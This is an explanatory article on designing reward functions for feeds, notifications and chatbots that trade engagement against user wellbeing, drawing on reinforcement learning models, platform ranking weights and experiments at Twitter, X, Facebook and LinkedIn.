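# Reward functions that balance engagement against user wellbeing

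## What do reward, value, engagement and wellbeing mean here?

A reward function is the rule that gives a learning system a score for each action in each situation. Social media feeds, notification services, health apps and chatbots all learn from such scores, which are based mostly on what users do, such as clicking, watching, replying and coming back the next day. These signals are plentiful and easy to collect, but they are only weakly related to whether the product makes users' lives better. Researchers and some companies have therefore tried to include wellbeing in the score. Their work draws on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. It also draws on survey research and the philosophy of welfare. Researchers in these fields sometimes use the same word to mean different things, especially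 "value".

### One notification

Suppose a phone app sends a user a notification about a news item. She will probably open it, but it may also interrupt her dinner. After enough interruptions, she will learn to ignore the app or switch its notifications off. O'Brien, Wu and colleagues (2022) studied this choice at Twitter in *Should I send this notification?*, using a system simple enough to illustrate all the basic terms.

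The state is the information the system uses to choose an action. At Twitter it included the user's type (one of six, based on her past behaviour with notifications), the predicted chance that she would open the notification, and her "streak", the number of notifications in a row that she had just opened or ignored. The two possible actions were to send the notification or not to send it. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. The reward was 1 if she opened the notification and 0 otherwise.

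A policy that maximises only the immediate reward will always send, because an unsent notification has no chance of an open and a sent one always has some. The harm comes later, so the objective has to take in later rewards too. The usual method is to add up all the rewards to come and to shrink each one by a discount factor, γ, for every step of delay. In the notation of Lin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems*, the value of taking action *a* in state *s* at step *t* is the expected discounted reward:

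Q(s, a) = E[ R₍t+1₎ + γR₍t+2₎ + γ²R₍t+3₎ + … | s, a ]

Here E is the average over all possible outcomes, given the policy the system follows afterwards. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps later counts for about a third as much as an immediate one, and with γ = 0.99, about nine tenths as much. Nobody observes this quantity directly, so a deployed system has only a value estimate, which is a prediction it builds from past behaviour.

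The notification problem now has a tidy answer. Let V₊ be the value of the user's future if she opens the notification, V₋ its value if she ignores it, and V₀ its value if she receives nothing. If she opens with probability *p*, sending is worth p(1 + γV₊) + (1 − p)γV₋ and holding back is worth γV₀. Sending is therefore better when

p > γ(V₀ − V₋) / (1 + γ(V₊ − V₋)).

With the invented figures γ = 0.9, V₀ = 2, V₊ = 2.1 and V₋ = 1.9, the threshold is about 7.6%, and the app should hold back anything less likely than that to be opened. If γ is 0, the threshold is also 0 and the app sends everything. O'Brien and colleagues computed a threshold of this sort for every combination of user type and streak.

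Finding the three future values is the difficult part. Twitter's logs showed that people open less than usual after ignoring several notifications, and more than usual after opening several. But somebody who ignores everything on weekdays and opens everything at weekends would produce the same pattern, whatever the app did. The researchers could not tell how much of the pattern was causal, so they guessed a fraction between 0 and 1 and tested several guesses on real users for 33 days. The version that treated a fifth of the pattern as causal sent 5.79% fewer notifications than Twitter's existing rule. The share of notifications that users opened rose by 7.96%, and the number of daily active users rose by 0.20%.

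Another group in the same experiment received every notification, up to the existing daily cap. Its daily use was higher still, at +0.41%, but its open rate fell by almost 12%. If one month of daily use were the only measure, Twitter should have sent them all. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that opens are not the true objective either, since a user may open a notification and get nothing out of it. They add that the right discount factor may be very close to 1, which is hard to measure and optimise.

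### What different systems learn from

Most large feeds instead use a ranker, which doesn't estimate the future in this way. For each candidate item, models predict how likely the user is to click, like, comment or keep watching. A formula combines these predictions into one score, and the feed shows the highest-scoring items first. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a summary of a workshop of specialists from seven major platforms and from academia, describes the core of such a ranker as a weighted sum of engagement predictions, often with hundreds of further terms. A ranker learns from past responses to single items, so it doesn't account for how today's items affect the user's habits next month unless somebody has chosen the weights with that in mind.

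A bandit algorithm learns by trying actions and observing the reward from each. It has to divide its attempts between actions that have earned high rewards so far and actions it has little data on. The basic version considers only the immediate reward, as if today's choice had no effect on the situation it will face tomorrow. That may be adequate for deciding which of ten notifications to send, but it works badly for deciding whether to send one at all, because the difficulty there is the effect on tomorrow.

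Full reinforcement learning takes that effect into account, as the Twitter system did, but the designer still has to define the reward. Two papers on LinkedIn notifications cover the same choice between sending and not sending, but with different rewards. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Notifications* (2022), the reward is a visit to the site before the next decision. In *Multi-objective Optimization of Notifications Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), it consists of clicks, visits and a penalty for volume. *Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers* (2025), by Ocejo, Wang and colleagues, describes a later LinkedIn system that chooses between a push notification, a quieter badge on the app's icon, and nothing. Its state includes recent notifications and the time since the user's last visit. Its rewards are predicted clicks,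 actual visits and a volume penalty meant to limit fatigue, and the system sums each separately over a fixed number of future steps. It raised sessions by 0.72% over the reinforcement-learning system it was tested against. The penalty is based on the number of messages, which is easy to count, and the data include no measure of fatigue itself.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, chatbots learn from people's choices between candidate responses, and training makes responses like the preferred ones more likely. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that language models should be optimised for wellbeing. They point out that these preference labels come from a single session and so favour whatever pleases the user at the next turn. A chatbot can therefore be trained with a reinforcement-learning algorithm and still have an objective that covers only the immediate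 reply and leaves out how the user fares the following week.

### Engagement, retention, performance and risk

Engagement is users' observable behaviour with an item or a system, such as clicks, likes, watch time or messages sent to a chatbot. Retention is whether they keep coming back, which companies measure by daily or monthly active users or by the number of sessions. The two can move in opposite directions. For example, a user who gets an answer in two minutes and returns later in the week scores low on engagement but high on retention. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company does not measure success by time spent or clicks, because less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. OpenAI does track whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and treats their return as evidence that ChatGPT is useful.

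Performance is how well a system does the task it exists for. A brushing app performs well if its users brush better, and a tutoring program if they learn more. The task of a video feed is harder to define, which partly explains why engagement is so often used as a proxy for performance there.

Risk is the chance that an action leads to harm, together with how bad the harm would be. It depends on whose harm is counted. In the Twitter study, the ongoing risk was that users would disable notifications. That is a loss for the company, but it may be a very good decision for a user who could not concentrate at work. An objective that penalizes lost subscribers therefore protects users only to the extent that their interests match the company's.

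### Wellbeing, and what it is not

Wellbeing here means how well a person's life goes over time, judged by her own report or by outcomes such as health. Anderson and colleagues likewise define it by a person's longer-term functioning rather than her feelings at the moment. People use the word for at least four things. Mood is how someone feels right now. Satisfaction with an item is what she thinks of a particular video or answer. Life evaluation is how she says her life is going overall when a survey asks. Flourishing, an idea that goes back to Aristotle, is living and functioning well, which includes health, competence, friendships and progress in what she cares about.

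Mood, app ratings, health and life satisfaction can differ after the same experience, such as hard exercise. Anderson and colleagues mention an athlete who is in real discomfort during a session and proud of a personal record at the end. Her mood is dreadful in the last few minutes, and if an app asked her then to rate the workout, she might well give it one star. Her health still improves over the following months, though her rating of her life as a whole may not change.

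Late-night scrolling, by contrast, is pleasant, and she may honestly say she liked each clip. No single night will change how she judges her life, but the lost sleep adds up, and she may know as she scrolls that it is bad for her. A system that learned from mood, or from ratings of single items, would score the scrolling higher than the exercise.

Philosophers disagree about what wellbeing consists in. A hedonist counts only pleasure and pain, but over a whole life, and so may still recommend that someone go to the gym even if they don't enjoy it. Someone who thinks wellbeing is getting what you want has to say which desire counts when a user at one in the morning wants both to watch another clip and to be rested. On a third view, goods such as health and knowledge count whether or not the person cares about them. Anderson and colleagues don't choose between these views, which is reasonable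 for most engineering purposes, but a designer who picks a survey question has in effect chosen one.

### What "the platform maximises X" can mean

Cunningham and colleagues sort the measures that platforms use into six classes, two of which are engagement and retention. A quality metric is a score for an item, such as a toxicity or informativeness rating, that does not depend on who is viewing it. An item-level survey is about one piece of content, and a user-level survey is about the user's overall experience or attitudes. User controls are settings such as "see less like this" or "block this user". Item-level surveys can measure satisfaction with an item, but only user-level surveys can measure how a person evaluates her life. Health outcomes, such as how well she slept, are outside all six classes unless somebody asks her about them.

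Any of these measures can serve as an objective at any of four levels. The lowest level is a formula for scoring items. Cunningham and colleagues call it the "value function", but "ranking function" is clearer because the formula has nothing to do with the discounted future value of reinforcement learning. The last column of the table uses time spent as an example.

| Level | What it is | What "the platform maximises time spent" would mean |
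|---|---|---|
| Company goal | An overall total by which a team or the whole company judges itself | Managers set a target for total hours |
| Holdout goal | The effect of new features over 6 to 12 months, against a group of users who do not get them | A team must show that its work added hours |
| Launch test | An experiment, usually of one or two weeks, on a single change | A change goes out if hours rise in the test |
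| Ranking function | The formula that orders the items in a feed | Predicted watch time carries a large weight in each item's score |

The same change can look good at one level and bad at another. Cunningham and colleagues cite an experiment in which Facebook removed several quality terms, mainly those that demoted clickbait and ad-heavy pages, from the ranking used for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions, but after two years they were less active. Facebook would have dropped the quality terms based on a launch test but kept them based on a holdout goal.

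Public arguments about platforms often confuse the levels. In February 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, testified in a Los Angeles trial over whether Instagram and YouTube addict and harm children. He said Meta had once set goals for time spent, but he had moved its teams away from them, towards "utility and value". According to Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* (2026), the plaintiff's lawyer, Mark Lanier, showed jurors internal "milestones" that projected daily use of Instagram rising from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 in 2026. Zuckerberg called time spent a "proxy" for whether people find the platform valuable. Both men may have been right about the documents, because a company can forecast a number without setting it as a team's target. Neither the forecast nor the lack of a target shows how much weight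 watch time has in the ranking function.

Meta still uses time spent as a measure. In its *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), the finance chief, Susan Li, reported that time spent on Instagram had grown by double digits over the year. She also said that a single ranking release for Reels, its short videos, had raised sessions by 0.15%, and she cited the accompanying gains in reshares and time spent as strong indicators that the system was matching content to users better. That inference depends on the premise that people will use a thing more if it is valuable to them. *Zuckerberg on whether addictive things get used more* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg stated this assumption in court, and that Lanier asked whether people also use addictive things more.

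For chatbots, too, a company's goals are separate from the training objective. OpenAI's disclaimer about time spent doesn't rule out a goal for the number of users, and the company had one. The Information reported in July 2026 that ChatGPT was close to a billion weekly users, seven months after OpenAI's target date for reaching a billion. In training, the score comes from judgements of responses.

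Wellbeing could serve at any of the four levels, but it is hard to use at the lower ones. Cunningham and colleagues found that changes to ranking typically move broad measures such as wellbeing by less than 0.05 of a standard deviation after one to six months, so a launch test of a week or two is unlikely to detect the effect. A ranking function requires a prediction for every item, and nobody can observe how a single video affected a person's life. Wellbeing can therefore enter the formula only through a proxy, a measurable quantity used in its place.

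## Why is engagement an unreliable measure of what users want?

Platforms usually treat engagement as evidence of preference. If people watch more cooking videos, platforms infer that they want more of them. Economists call this revealed preference, and it works as long as people's choices match what they want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models what happens when they don't match. It starts with a party guest who absent-mindedly empties a bowl of potato chips. Her host may conclude that she loves chips and refill the bowl, while she is hoping that somebody will move it out of reach. The platform in the model makes the same kind of mistake, even though its only goal is to make users happy, because it can observe their behavior but not how much they benefit.

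### A session with two selves

In the model, a user looks at items one after another, and two selves share control over when she stops. One is impulsive and reacts to the item in front of her. The other is reflective and thinks about the session as a whole. Kleinberg and colleagues call them system 1 and system 2, and they take the reflective self's preferences to be what the user really wants. Four numbers describe a session (the *p* and *v* here are unrelated to those in the notification example):

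- *p* is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self. When it does, she goes straight on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call this quality "moreishness".
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still has something to gain from another one.
- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self while she is still gaining.
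- *W* is what she would get from spending the same time on something else.

The session falls into two phases. In the first, the reflective self is still gaining, so she stays whatever the impulsive self does. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each is worth v − W to her. The second phase starts once the reflective self has had enough. She would now like to leave, but she gets the chance only when an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self. If the last useful item already fails to appeal, she leaves at once. On average she sits through p/(1 − p) further items, which give her nothing and cost her W each. Adding the two phases gives:

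Expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app. She can foresee how sessions tend to go, so she stays away if the expected net benefit is negative, and both quantities are then zero.

Take v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8. The first phase then lasts five items and is worth 5 in total. With p = 0.5, she sits through one unwanted item on average, so the session lasts 6 items and has a net benefit of 4. If the platform changes its content and p rises to 0.8, she sits through four unwanted items on average, the session grows to 9 items, and the net benefit falls to 1. An experiment would record a 50% rise in session length, but the data would not show that users had lost three quarters of the benefit. If p rose to 0.85, the net benefit would be about −0.7 and she would stop using the platform.

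The user breaks even at p = 5/6, where sessions are ten items long. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can change only moreishness, the content that maximises session length always leaves the user with a benefit of exactly zero. If the platform kept increasing moreishness, engagement would climb steadily and then users would quit all at once.

Sessions can also grow longer because users are benefiting more. If p stays at 0.5 and q rises from 0.8 to 0.875, the content stays useful for longer. Sessions again grow from 6 items to 9, but this time the benefit rises from 4 to 7. The average session length is the same after either change, so the platform can't use it to tell which change it has made.

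### When more engagement does mean more benefit

A platform cannot set p, q or v directly. It selects content by features it can observe, such as topic, length or creator, and each selection results in some combination of the three hidden values. Kleinberg and colleagues call the set of combinations available to a platform its content manifold. In mathematics, a manifold is a curve, a surface or a higher-dimensional equivalent, and this one lies in the space whose axes are p, q and v. As the platform experiments with features, it moves to different points on the manifold, but it cannot observe the manifold itself.

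Moreishness and value may well rise together, since a funnier video can be both harder to stop watching and more enjoyable. The table keeps q at 0.8 and W at 1, and compares content whose value stays at 2 with content whose value rises with p.

| p | Items per session, if she comes | Net benefit when v = 2 | Net benefit when v = 2 + p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 | 6.5 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 | 5 |
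| 0.85 | 10.7 | −0.7 (stays away) | 3.6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | −4 (stays away) | 0.5 |

In the last column, benefit rises with engagement until p is a little above 0.5. After that, benefit falls as engagement rises, and at p = 0.9 the user spends 14 items' worth of time for almost no gain. A designer who had tested only the first step would have correctly concluded that engagement was a good guide there, but would then have kept increasing it after the benefit began to fall.

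Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that the content that maximises engagement can be worse for users than the best available content for only two reasons. Either it is more moreish, or it stays useful for longer while offering less per item. The second reason doesn't require any weakness of will. For example, someone who needs information may sit through a series of long instructional videos to get it, when one short video would have served her better.

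A matching result shows that engagement is a good proxy on a platform where nothing is very moreish and everything is about equally valuable, though few large feeds would fit that description. Suppose that p never exceeds some small number α, and that the average value of content always differs from a typical value v₀ by less than β. Then a platform that maximises engagement leaves the user worse off by at most 2β times the length of her ideal session, plus α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α). This bound approaches zero as α and β do.

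A platform can partly check whether long sessions reflect what users want. It can survey people after sessions to see whether the longest ones leave them better or worse off. It can also insert a suggested break and see how many people leave then, since a break gives the reflective self a chance to take over. Finally, it can count how many people visit at all. With v = 2, a second user whose outside value is 1.3 instead of 1 gains about 2.2 from a session when p is 0.5 but would lose about 1.7 when p is 0.8. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 therefore lengthens the first user's sessions but drives the second user away. Long sessions combined with fewer visitors are a warning sign that a platform would miss if it tracked session length but not retention.

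The model is deliberately simple. In it, items are worth nothing once the reflective self has had enough, and past use doesn't change what the user wants in future, so it leaves out habit formation. Its hardest assumption to defend is that the reflective self is always right. For example, someone who plans to read about pensions but watches comedians instead may have made the better choice for that evening.

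### How far ahead a user must look to steer the system

Users may be able to teach a platform what they want when it can't infer this on its own. Most people have tried, by scrolling quickly past a type of video in the hope of seeing less of it. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) analyzes when this is worth the effort.

One of his examples is a person who opens a music service at work. She wants calm music, but she is a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting and keep her listening for longer. In this model, the reflective self decides whether to accept a recommendation, and the impulsive self determines how long she listens. The service maximises listening time and learns what kind of listener she is from what she accepts. If she accepts the singer's songs, the service will keep recommending them. If she refuses them, the service learns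 from the refusal, but she goes without music that she would have somewhat enjoyed.

When listeners like her make up a large enough share of the audience, their refusals can make calm music the default. When there are too few of them, everything depends on how far ahead she looks. Let r(b) be her reward from calm music and r(a) her smaller reward from the singer, and let γ be her own discount factor, as opposed to the system's. Her effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of recommendations ahead that she takes into account. Refusing is worth it only if

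1/(1 − γ) > r(b) / (r(b) − r(a)).

If calm music is worth 10 to her and the singer 8, she has to look more than five recommendations ahead. If the singer is worth only 5, looking two ahead is enough. She has to look furthest ahead when the tempting option is nearly as good as the one she wants, though she also loses less by giving in. A user who doesn't look far enough ahead accepts every tempting item, and the system keeps recommending such items. Shirali describes this as the algorithm aligning the user to its own objective.

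A button that lets her signal disinterest at a small cost in effort, c, shortens the horizon she needs. She can then express her preference by pressing it, without having to refuse the singer altogether. The threshold becomes

[r(b) − (k·r(a) − c)] / (r(b) − r(a)),

where *k* is the time she would spend on a calm item divided by the time she would spend on a tempting one. Suppose the singer holds her twice as long as calm music, so that k is 0.5, and pressing the button costs her 1. The threshold falls from 5 recommendations to 3.5. If the singer holds her ten times as long and the button costs 0.5, it falls only to about 4.9. The button thus helps least where the temptation is strongest.

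Shirali assumes that users know their own rewards and that the system starts with an accurate model of how each type of user behaves. Both assumptions make steering easier than it is in practice. Platforms have had "see less like this" buttons for years, but Cunningham and colleagues report that people seldom use them.

### What users say about the posts that ranking selects

A simple way to test whether real feeds drift away from what people want is to ask them. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) surveyed 806 Twitter users, recruited through an online crowd-working site, in February 2023. Each participant installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown them. At the same moment, the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed.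 Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it, what emotions it expressed, and how it made them feel.

Overall, people rated the tweets chosen by Twitter's ranking slightly higher than the most recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 standard deviations lower. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the site.

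The difference in emotional tone was larger. Tweets chosen by the ranking expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. They were also more hostile to the other political side (0.24) and left readers feeling worse about that side (−0.17). Readers reported more of all four emotions the study measured (anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness). Milli and colleagues had expected the ranked tweets to make people happier and less angry, assuming that a platform tuned for retention would favour pleasant experiences.

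The researchers then re-sorted each person's roughly twenty tweets by that person's own answers and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but mainly because it had fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Ranking by what people say they want therefore doesn't guarantee a healthier feed, and an answer about a single tweet is still far from a measure of wellbeing.

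The study covers one platform at one point in time, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The chronological feed is also an imperfect baseline, because people choose whom to follow partly from what the ranking has shown them. Even with these limits, the study offers useful evidence that the ranking did about as well as recency at finding tweets people wanted, and did worse on political tweets.

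A newer audit suggests the kind of engagement matters. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in September and October 2024. They asked participants how much they cared about values such as tradition, caring and security, and used a language model to label the values expressed in the posts on their feeds. A rank correlation of 1 would mean a feed's priorities matched the person's exactly, and −1 would mean they were reversed. The average correlation was 0.30 for posts from accounts people followed, but −0.15 for the posts among these that the algorithm promoted. The mismatch was greater for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

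Replies are the most likely reason that engagement is an unreliable measure of what users want. The posts people liked or reposted matched their values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For posts they replied to, the correlation was close to zero, and slightly negative for Democrats. According to code that Twitter published in 2023, the ranking can give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Someone who replies angrily to a post she finds appalling could therefore be shown more posts like it. Epstein and colleagues present this as a possible mechanism but have not tested it causally, and their data on individual engagement come from only 149 people. A mismatch in values also doesn't prove that a post was unwelcome, because some people enjoy arguing or think they ought to.

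Companies still have a reason to reward replies. The platform specialists at the workshop Cunningham and colleagues describe had generally found that engagement requiring more effort, such as a long comment, better predicted whether people would keep coming back. A signal can therefore predict retention well even if it is a poor guide to what a user cares about.

### What people do when they can restrain themselves

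Surveys can also mislead, because people may say they want worthy things and then never look at them. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song avoided some of this problem in *Digital Addiction* (2022) by giving people a way to act on their intentions. In 2020 they ran a randomised experiment with about 2,000 American adults whose Android phones had an app that recorded their use. The experiment focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

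The researchers offered one randomly chosen group money to use these apps less for about three weeks. The group cut its use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. It continued to use the apps less than others did after the payments stopped, as one would expect if using them is partly a habit. Another randomly chosen group received a tool for setting daily time limits on their own apps, with no payment for using it. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or about 16%. Someone who always kept to her plans in the moment would not need such a tool.

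Allcott and colleagues used these results and an economic model of habit and self-control to estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. The figure depends on the model, and people who volunteer for a study of phone use may be more eager than most to cut down. If the estimate is right, most use has other causes, so engagement is still a signal of what people want, but one with a large error.

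They also found that participants were partly unaware of their self-control problems. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, a user who gains nothing from a session stays away because she can foresee how it will go. But a user who underestimates p will keep coming back to sessions that leave her worse off.

### What happens when ranking by engagement is switched off

The best evidence in favour of ranking by engagement comes from experiments in which several platforms moved random groups of users to feeds that show posts mostly in chronological order. Facebook tried this in 2018 and found that time spent was 3% lower after ten days and still falling. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) describes a larger change, in which researchers moved consenting users of Facebook and Instagram to chronological feeds during the 2020 American election. Over three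 months, time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Twitter has kept a small group on a chronological feed since 2016, and these users saw about 38% fewer posts a day than others.

*Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023) estimates that ranking feeds by engagement raises daily active users by 1% to 9% and time spent by 10% to 99% in the long run. The workshop participants reported that these effects lasted for months or years.

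The lower time spent is ambiguous, because in the two-selves model a chronological feed could shorten sessions either by being less useful or by tempting people less to keep scrolling. The lower retention is better evidence. If ranking only tempted people to stay once they had opened the app, removing it should make the app more attractive to the reflective self and bring more people back, but fewer came back. Ranking by engagement evidently finds posts that many people think are worth opening the app for, which is unsurprising because much of a typical chronological feed is uninteresting.

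Retention does not measure how much people gain. In the worked example, the user opens the app whether her benefit is 4 or 1, so a count of daily users would not distinguish the two cases. Allcott and colleagues found habit and unawareness in their participants, which further weakens the inference from retention to benefit. A chronological feed is also a weak baseline, because showing that ranking by engagement does better than no ranking does not show that it does better than ranking by something else.

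These experiments also don't isolate engagement. The ordinary feeds in the comparison included many terms for the quality of posts, which can increase retention on their own. When YouTube demoted videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-like, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and risen above that of a holdout group. Cunningham explains such results by noting that engagement reflects a person's immediate reaction. That reaction is enough to judge a joke or a photograph, but a headline can be fascinating and false. If a platform ranks by clicks, publishers who are willing to lie have more fascinating headlines to choose from.

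In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed in the summer of 2023 and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks; 4,965 people completed the study. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one lowered engagement by 0.06 standard deviations, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Neither switch had a significant effect on life satisfaction.

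People who used the algorithmic feed began to follow accounts it had shown them and kept following those accounts after the algorithm was turned off, which may explain the asymmetry. The algorithm's earlier choices still affected what they saw, so an experiment that switches ranking off can understate the effect ranking has had.

All these experiments also changed the feeds of individual users while nearly everybody else's stayed the same. In a separate essay, Cunningham (2023) notes that the 2020 election experiments left the feeds of participants' friends and family unchanged. Participants therefore still read posts that their friends wrote for an audience the algorithm selected. If a platform switched off ranking for everyone, people might post different things, and no experiment on individual users can measure that.

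## How are engagement, performance, risk and wellbeing combined into one objective?

Designers who don't trust engagement on its own can add other measures to the objective, but they then need a rule for changes that improve one measure and worsen another. For example, a change to a feed may make people use it more and sleep less. The most common rule is to multiply each measure by a weight and add the results.

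### The weights Twitter and X have published

On 31 March 2023 Twitter published much of the code behind its For You feed. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan notes that no major platform had released its engagement formula before. The formula is the usual weighted sum of predictions, where each P is the probability that a particular viewer will take some action on a post and each w is the weight on that action:

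score = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + … + wₙPₙ

Twitter kept the weights outside the code because it adjusted them often, and it changed them soon after the release. A reply was at first worth 27 retweets, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. A reply is worth 13.5 retweets in the revised list in Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*.

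X is the only major social network to have opened parts of its recommendation code, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). For a time, the code for its newer ranker showed only whether each weight was positive or negative, according to PPC Land's *How X's algorithm silently kills your links without explicitly penalizing them*. X released the values on 13 August 2026. A Russian security site lists them in Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like", 2026), and Social Media Today gives the same figures, rounded.

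| Predicted action | Weight in 2023, as revised | Weight in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost (retweet) | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Copying the post's link | — | 20 |
| Negative feedback such as "not interested" | −74 | −43.2 |
| Blocking the author | — | −31.2 |
| Muting the author | — | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −369 | −234 |

X gives a report a weight of −234 and a like a weight of 0.5. Each weight multiplies the probability that this particular viewer will take that action, not the number of people who have already done so. People soon claimed that one report cancels out 468 likes, and Antipov describes the correction that X added to the code the next day. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so the report term typically subtracts less than half of what the like term adds. With a small weight, the report term would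 hardly affect the ranking.

Two invented posts show how the terms interact. A friend's holiday photo has a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and almost no chance of a report, so it scores 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10 with the 2026 weights. A provocative political post has a 5% chance of a like and a 6% chance of a reply, which together give 0.325. It ranks above the photo unless its chance of a report is more than about 0.1%. With the 2023 weights, that threshold was about 0.18%. X reduced the report weight from −369 to −234 but cut the reply weight by a larger proportion, so the penalty for a report is now stricter relative to the reward for a reply. Only the ratios between weights affect the ranking, since doubling all of them would leave the order of the posts unchanged.

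A predicted reply used to have 27 times the weight of a predicted like, and now has 10 times. This partly supports a claim by Nikita Bier, X's former head of product. 404 Media's *X's algorithm feeds off ragebait and impacts Democrats more, study finds* reports that he responded to the study by Epstein and colleagues by saying that the algorithm had once favoured replies but no longer did. However, *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted walk-through of the 2026 code, describes a bonus of 15 on the reply weight for original posts between people who follow each other. For those posts, a predicted reply has 40 times the weight of a predicted like.

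The same walk-through lists a weight of 0.004 for every second the viewer is likely to spend on a post. Twenty-five seconds would add 0.10, as much as likes and replies together add to the holiday photo's score. In 2023 Narayanan had welcomed the absence of a term like this, because a term like this would promote posts that people can't help staring at but would never choose to share.

The weights don't reliably show how serious X considers each action. Blocking someone is a stronger rejection than muting them, yet muting has nearly twice the penalty, probably because each weight reflects both how much the action matters and how rare it is.

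None of the listed terms measures wellbeing. For example, someone who lies awake scrolling may never mute or report anybody. Full reinforcement learning does not solve this by itself, because its reward can be a weighted sum of the same kind. *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems* (Zou, Song and colleagues, 2019) adds up clicks, the number of items a user scrolls through, and a term that grows as the time between visits shrinks. If a return after one day adds 1 to the reward, a return after four days adds 0.25. The paper treats a quick return as a sign of satisfaction, so the system gets the highest reward from a user who can't stay away.

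### What a weight on wellbeing can and cannot select

Suppose a company has three versions of its feed, A, B and C, and has somehow measured what each does to engagement and wellbeing. Zero wellbeing means that users are as well off as they would be without the feed. For now, assume that each version affects all its users alike. The company scores them by

score = engagement + w × wellbeing

and has to choose w.

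| Policy | Engagement | Wellbeing | Score if w = 0 | Score if w = 0.5 | Score if w = 1 | Score if w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −4 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| B | 6 | −2 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |

A wins if w is below 1, and C wins if it is above 1. B never wins, because it beats A only when w is above 2 and beats C only when w is below 0.5. B loses even though it is a reasonable compromise, better for users than A and more engaging than C, because a mixture of A and C does better on average. If two thirds of users got A and one third got C, average wellbeing would be −2, the same as under B, and average engagement would be 8 instead of 6. A weighted sum can never make a policy the sole winner if a mixture of others matches it on one measure and beats it on the other. If B's engagement were 9, B would win for any w between 0.5 and 1.25.

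The choice also changes abruptly. A team that raises w in small steps from zero will see no effect until w passes 1, when engagement falls by 60%. The team might conclude that improving wellbeing requires giving up far too much engagement, although the mixture shows that smaller improvements were possible with a smaller loss.

The weight is an exchange rate, and setting it requires somebody to decide how much engagement a point of wellbeing is worth. It also depends on the units. If the company rescored its wellbeing survey from a 10-point scale to a 100-point scale and left w alone, it would have made wellbeing ten times as important by accident. Performance and risk can enter in the same way:

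score = w₁ × engagement + w₂ × performance + w₃ × wellbeing − w₄ × risk

Each extra term needs its own weight relative to the others, and overlapping terms count the same thing twice. In a brushing app, for example, people who brush more will probably also open the app more, so rewarding both may count one improvement twice.

### Setting a limit instead

Many people find it easier to name an unacceptable level of harm than an exchange rate. A constraint lets them do that:

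maximise engagement, subject to average wellbeing ≥ −2.

If every user must get the same version, the best choice is B, which no weight could select, because A breaks the limit and C has less engagement. If the company can give different versions to different users, it does better by mixing A and C. Let *s* be the share of users who get A. Average engagement is then 4 + 6s and average wellbeing is 2 − 6s. The limit caps *s* at two thirds, which gives an average engagement of 8.

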